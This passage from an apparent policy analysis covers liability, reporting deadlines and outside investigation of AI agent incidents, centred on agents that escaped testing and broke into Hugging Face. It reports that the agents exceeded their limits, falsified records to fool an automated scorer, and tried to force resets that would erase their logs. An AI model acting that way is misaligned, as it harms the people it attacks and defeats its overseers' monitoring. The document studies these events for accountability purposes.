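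That is an increase of 4.4%, but October has an extra day, and the daily average rose by only 1.1%. Submissions might have grown faster without the cap, so one month doesn't show that the cap failed. Its effect is limited because it doesn't restrict people who submit one or two papers each, and co-authors can take turns submitting. A cap on public comments would have the same weakness, and it would have made no difference in Southern California if each of the 20,000 messages carried a different name.

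A single objection can also slow a government down. Agencies use direct final rules to make uncontroversial changes quickly, but they have to withdraw a rule if it receives adverse comments. None of the 12 major direct final rules that GAO reviewed had to be withdrawn. An agent instructed to oppose every such rule could send each one back to the ordinary procedure. Each objection would cost the agent's owner a few cents and perhaps delay the rule by years. Agencies can guard against this by accepting only objections that give a specific reason why the rule would be wrong or wouldn't work, as the FDA does when it asks for "significant" adverse comments. A capable agent may still be able to supply such a reason, and if it is a good one, the agency should withdraw the rule.

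## Reporting, investigating and assigning liability afterwards

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its website chatbot had given wrong advice about bereavement fares 15 months earlier. Blycha and colleagues note that the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The wait did little harm, because the money was worth almost as much in 2024 as in 2022. Slow review after the event is enough for a mistake like this, and having a person check every answer in advance would have cost far more than C$800.

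In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained when a society can rely on lawsuits and when it needs safety rules in advance. He thought liability generally has the advantage that private parties know more about the risks than regulators do, and that it costs less to run. He thought regulation has the advantage when whoever causes the harm might be unable to pay for it or might never be sued.

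### When liability works for AI agents

A company usually knows more about its own activities than a regulator does, so the threat of liability can lead it to take precautions that no official would think of. A company that uses an AI agent for purchasing, for example, knows what it normally buys and from whom. The advantage is smaller with a new AI model. OpenAI knew far more than any regulator about the agents it was testing in July 2026, but it didn't foresee what hundreds of them would do together. An agency that received incident reports from every developer might notice such a pattern sooner than any one developer could.

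Blycha and colleagues argue that a developer can be liable even if nobody could have predicted exactly what its agent would do, because courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. After so many published incidents, a company that deploys an agent ought to know that the agent may exceed its instructions.

A bigger problem is that a company may be unable to pay for the harm its agent causes. Suppose a start-up with $10 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the start-up can lose only what it owns, so its expected liability is $100,000 a year. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year and halves the risk would save the public an expected $5 million a year but save the start-up only $50,000, so the start-up won't buy it. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers charged more for riskier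 agents, but they have little history on which to base their prices.

Companies can also escape lawsuits because the victims don't know who harmed them, because each victim lost too little to sue over, or because the harm appears years later. Even Hugging Face needed about a week and some luck to identify its attacker, and a small shop might never identify its own. If only one victim in five can identify an agent's owner, the owner expects to pay for a fifth of the harm. Courts could in theory award five times the damages, but they would need to know what fraction of victims can identify the owner, and many owners couldn't pay.

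Whether review or liability is cheaper to run depends on how often things go wrong. Reviewing the example fleet's 2,000 hard-to-reverse actions costs $10,000 a day, or $300,000 a month. If the fleet caused one lawsuit a month, with combined legal fees of $30,000 for everyone involved, liability would be much cheaper. But the fleet takes two harmful actions a day, and if each led to a lawsuit, legal fees would reach $1.8 million a month.

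Shavell argued that it is often best to combine liability with regulation. Liability alone works well when an agent makes ordinary commercial mistakes and can be traced to a solvent company. It works badly when nobody can trace the owner or when the agent could do more damage than its owner can pay for. Such agents need rules, holds or checks in advance.

Blycha and colleagues consider it an open question whether the law should impose strict liability on whoever deploys an agent. Under strict liability, a victim would have to prove only that the agent caused the harm, not that its deployer was careless. This would help victims, since the deployer usually holds the evidence of carelessness. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage companies from using agents at all unless they have a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

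### Reporting deadlines

Regulators can't review incidents they never hear about, so several laws require companies to report serious ones. These laws set different deadlines and count them from different events.

| Rule | Status | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
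| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider, or in some cases the business using the system, becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
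| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force | The Act doesn't specify | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice for those models | Voluntary | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in a House committee | The company becomes aware of a covered incident | 15 days |

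California's deadlines come from the section of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack, and New York's come from the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the New York law's start date. The EU's figures are maximums. A provider of a high-risk system must report as soon as it has established that the system probably caused the incident, even if that takes only a day.

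The New York and California laws cover few companies. Both apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two developers publicly known to meet that threshold, OpenAI and xAI. A company that builds a purchasing agent on another company's model has no duty to report under either law.

The laws also cover few incidents. In New York, a critical safety incident generally involves death, bodily injury or a catastrophe (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage). An incident can also qualify without such harm if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's definition is nearly identical.

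The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have owed a report only under the deception category. Some of the agents falsified parts of their own records, but in all the reasoning about this that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that falls under the category. The public can't check whether OpenAI filed a report, because California and New York both exempt these reports from their public-records laws. California's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later.

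### Why a shorter deadline may not help

If the attack had been reportable under all three sets of rules and each clock had started with OpenAI's alert on 19 July, reports would have been due by 22 July in New York, 24 July under the EU code and 3 August in California. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, so a report sent that day would have met all three deadlines. By then, its agents had been on the internet for 13 days and the attack had been over for eight.

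If OpenAI had taken another month to notice, every deadline would have been a month later. A rule that starts the clock when a company becomes aware of an incident therefore gives a company with poor monitoring more time than one with good monitoring. Cutting California's deadline from 15 days to three would save up to 12 days after detection, but it would not make companies detect incidents sooner.

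New York's wording partly addresses this, because the 72-hour reporting period can start before a company recognises what happened. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found a serious compromise of an internal server. If those facts had been enough to support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident had occurred, the report would have been due by 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet. This is a generous reading of the law, though, and the wording doesn't help when a company has no alert at all.

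Requiring states and developers to act on victims' reports would probably save more time than a shorter deadline would. Both states must let the public report incidents, but neither requires its office to review those reports, and the reporting rules don't oblige developers to search their logs. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion by about 13 July, six days before OpenAI's alert. If California's Office of Emergency Services had received a report that day and asked the largest developers to search their logs, OpenAI might have found its agents within a day or two.

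New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for later ones. A legislature that wanted faster detection could make the penalty grow with the time since the agent's first harmful action. This would give companies a reason to pay for monitoring, but some might be tempted to hide how long an incident had lasted.

### Records to keep for a later review

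A court or investigator working months later needs to know what the agent did, which agent did it, who is responsible for it and how the model behaves. The Hugging Face investigation had trouble with nearly all of these, even though OpenAI had far better records than most companies would.

The agents' transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them with their own method. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the isolated environments in which the agents ran had been resetting. Some agents tried to cause a reset because it would have wiped the recent part of their record. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that this had worked by 13 July. A company should therefore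 log each action with its time and result, in a place the agent can't reach.

Agents on the message board chose their own names. One called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, and another with the same task took a similar name, so the investigators had to trace messages back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Hugging Face couldn't do this because it saw only an intruder with stolen credentials. AULA's register would help a victim identify an agent only if its owner had registered it.

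Someone must also be liable for harm the agent causes. One company may train the model, another may build the agent and a third may give it instructions, so each can blame the others. A contract or statute should name one company that a victim can sue first. The companies may then spend years arguing over who ultimately pays, but the victim won't have to wait for them to settle it.

Investigators need to be able to use the preserved model. OpenAI encrypted the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents and cut off its own researchers' access. The investigators couldn't query it, so they couldn't test whether it would attack again under different instructions. OpenAI had good reasons to restrict access to a model that had just broken into another company, but investigators should be able to run such a model in a secure facility. They also need the instructions, tools and permissions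 it had during the attack, because it may behave differently without them.

Records of ordinary agents' actions take little storage. If each of the example fleet's 200,000 daily actions produces ten kilobytes of records, a year's records total about 730 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap hard drive. Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping them, since they will contain customers' addresses, payments and messages. A company can limit access and delete routine records after a fixed period, as long as it stops deleting once someone reports an incident. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to keep incident records for at least five years.

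### How the outside investigation was run

On 29 July, the three investigators from METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to limit their investigation to seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether the agents hid their actions. OpenAI added the question of whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The formal period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later.

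The agreement excluded several questions that a regulator would want answered:

- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances;
- how training had produced the behaviour;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs worked.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings. In return, the investigators could describe these terms and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They reported that it had removed nothing important apart from cuts marked in the text, one of which concerned how the research model was trained and used.

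The plan allowed two days on site, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues substantially revised their account after each return visit. If they had stopped after two days, their public report would have relied on a much smaller sample chosen by the company under investigation.

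Critics objected that few other industries would call this investigation independent. OpenAI set the scope, held the records, could cut the text and could decline to invite anyone next time. Critics also objected to the investigators' reliance on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These are serious weaknesses, but the investigators disclosed them, took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, and spoke at some length with nine of its researchers. The findings are valuable evidence about what the agents did, but they can't establish whether OpenAI managed the risk properly, because nobody asked the investigators to examine that.

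### Investigators with legal powers

METR had already proposed a broader plan, which The Decoder describes in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. AI companies would log incidents systematically, and outside researchers would lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The researchers could run the models involved, interview staff and search training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner. In May it had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, so investigators would have to choose which ones to examine.

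A company could refuse all of this, so some critics want a law requiring companies to admit investigators after a serious enough incident, as airlines and manufacturers must after a crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, can enter premises, inspect records and compel testimony. It decides what to investigate and publishes its own conclusions. Its full reports often take one to two years, but it usually issues a preliminary report within about a month.

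The US National Transportation Safety Board can't fine anyone or change the rules, and federal law bars its final reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can still use the underlying facts. Separating investigation from punishment and liability gives witnesses less reason to be guarded. An AI equivalent could face the same choice between learning what happened and helping victims prove their case, and giving the two jobs to separate bodies seems the best compromise.

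The NTSB also depends on the companies it investigates. Manufacturers lend it engineers who understand the aircraft, but can't send lawyers or insurers in that role. An AI board would need similar help from developers, at least at first. But unlike the METR and Redwood team, the board could demand a missing file and publish without the company's approval.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, 118 days after the company disclosed its role in the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a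 community shares.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it monitored and contained them. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs. It also describes attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases that hold health information.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. How serious that gap is depends on what the other incidents were. Bonta says OpenAI refused to provide details and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

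How OpenAI learned of its loss of control is disputed, and the answer bears directly on its monitoring. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert came on 19 July, a day before the two companies connected their investigations. The court may have to decide which account is right, and dated logs would settle the question quickly.

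Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000. If each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face is one, they would owe $88 million. Misleading statements could produce a much larger number of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge had counted individual communications as violations.

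OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, and will keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other developers have had similar incidents, so his objection has some merit. But it is a weak legal defence and doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own monitoring.

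The case is at an early stage, and the court hasn't ruled on any allegations. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta was still introducing the suit to the public in his newsletter on 22 November. Public nuisance cases can be very slow. Local governments in California sued paint manufacturers over lead paint in 2000, won on a nuisance theory and settled for $305 million in 2019. Bonta could ask for a temporary order much sooner, but he would have to persuade a judge that OpenAI's current tests are still dangerous.

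### What later remedies can repair

Courts are good at returning money, and they can cancel an unauthorised contract or order a company to correct a false record. These remedies work if the victim can prove what happened, find the responsible person and wait for a ruling, and if that person can pay. A large company can usually wait a year to recover $50,000, but if an agent misdirects a tenant's rent, she may lose her home before a court can get the money back.

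Some remedies arrive too late to repair all the harm. Australia refunded people who had paid debts that Robodebt wrongly claimed they owed, but a refund couldn't undo years of anxiety or the loans some had taken out to pay. An order to change how a company tests its agents protects people in the future without helping those already harmed.

Courts cannot undo a death, a leak of medical files or the deletion of an archive that has no copy. A judge could order OpenAI to delete any private source code its agents took, but copies might remain on the outside services that the agents also used to share files. Courts can award money for such harms, and the prospect of paying may make companies more careful, but only if they expect to be caught and have enough to lose. Otherwise, the protection has to come before the agent acts.
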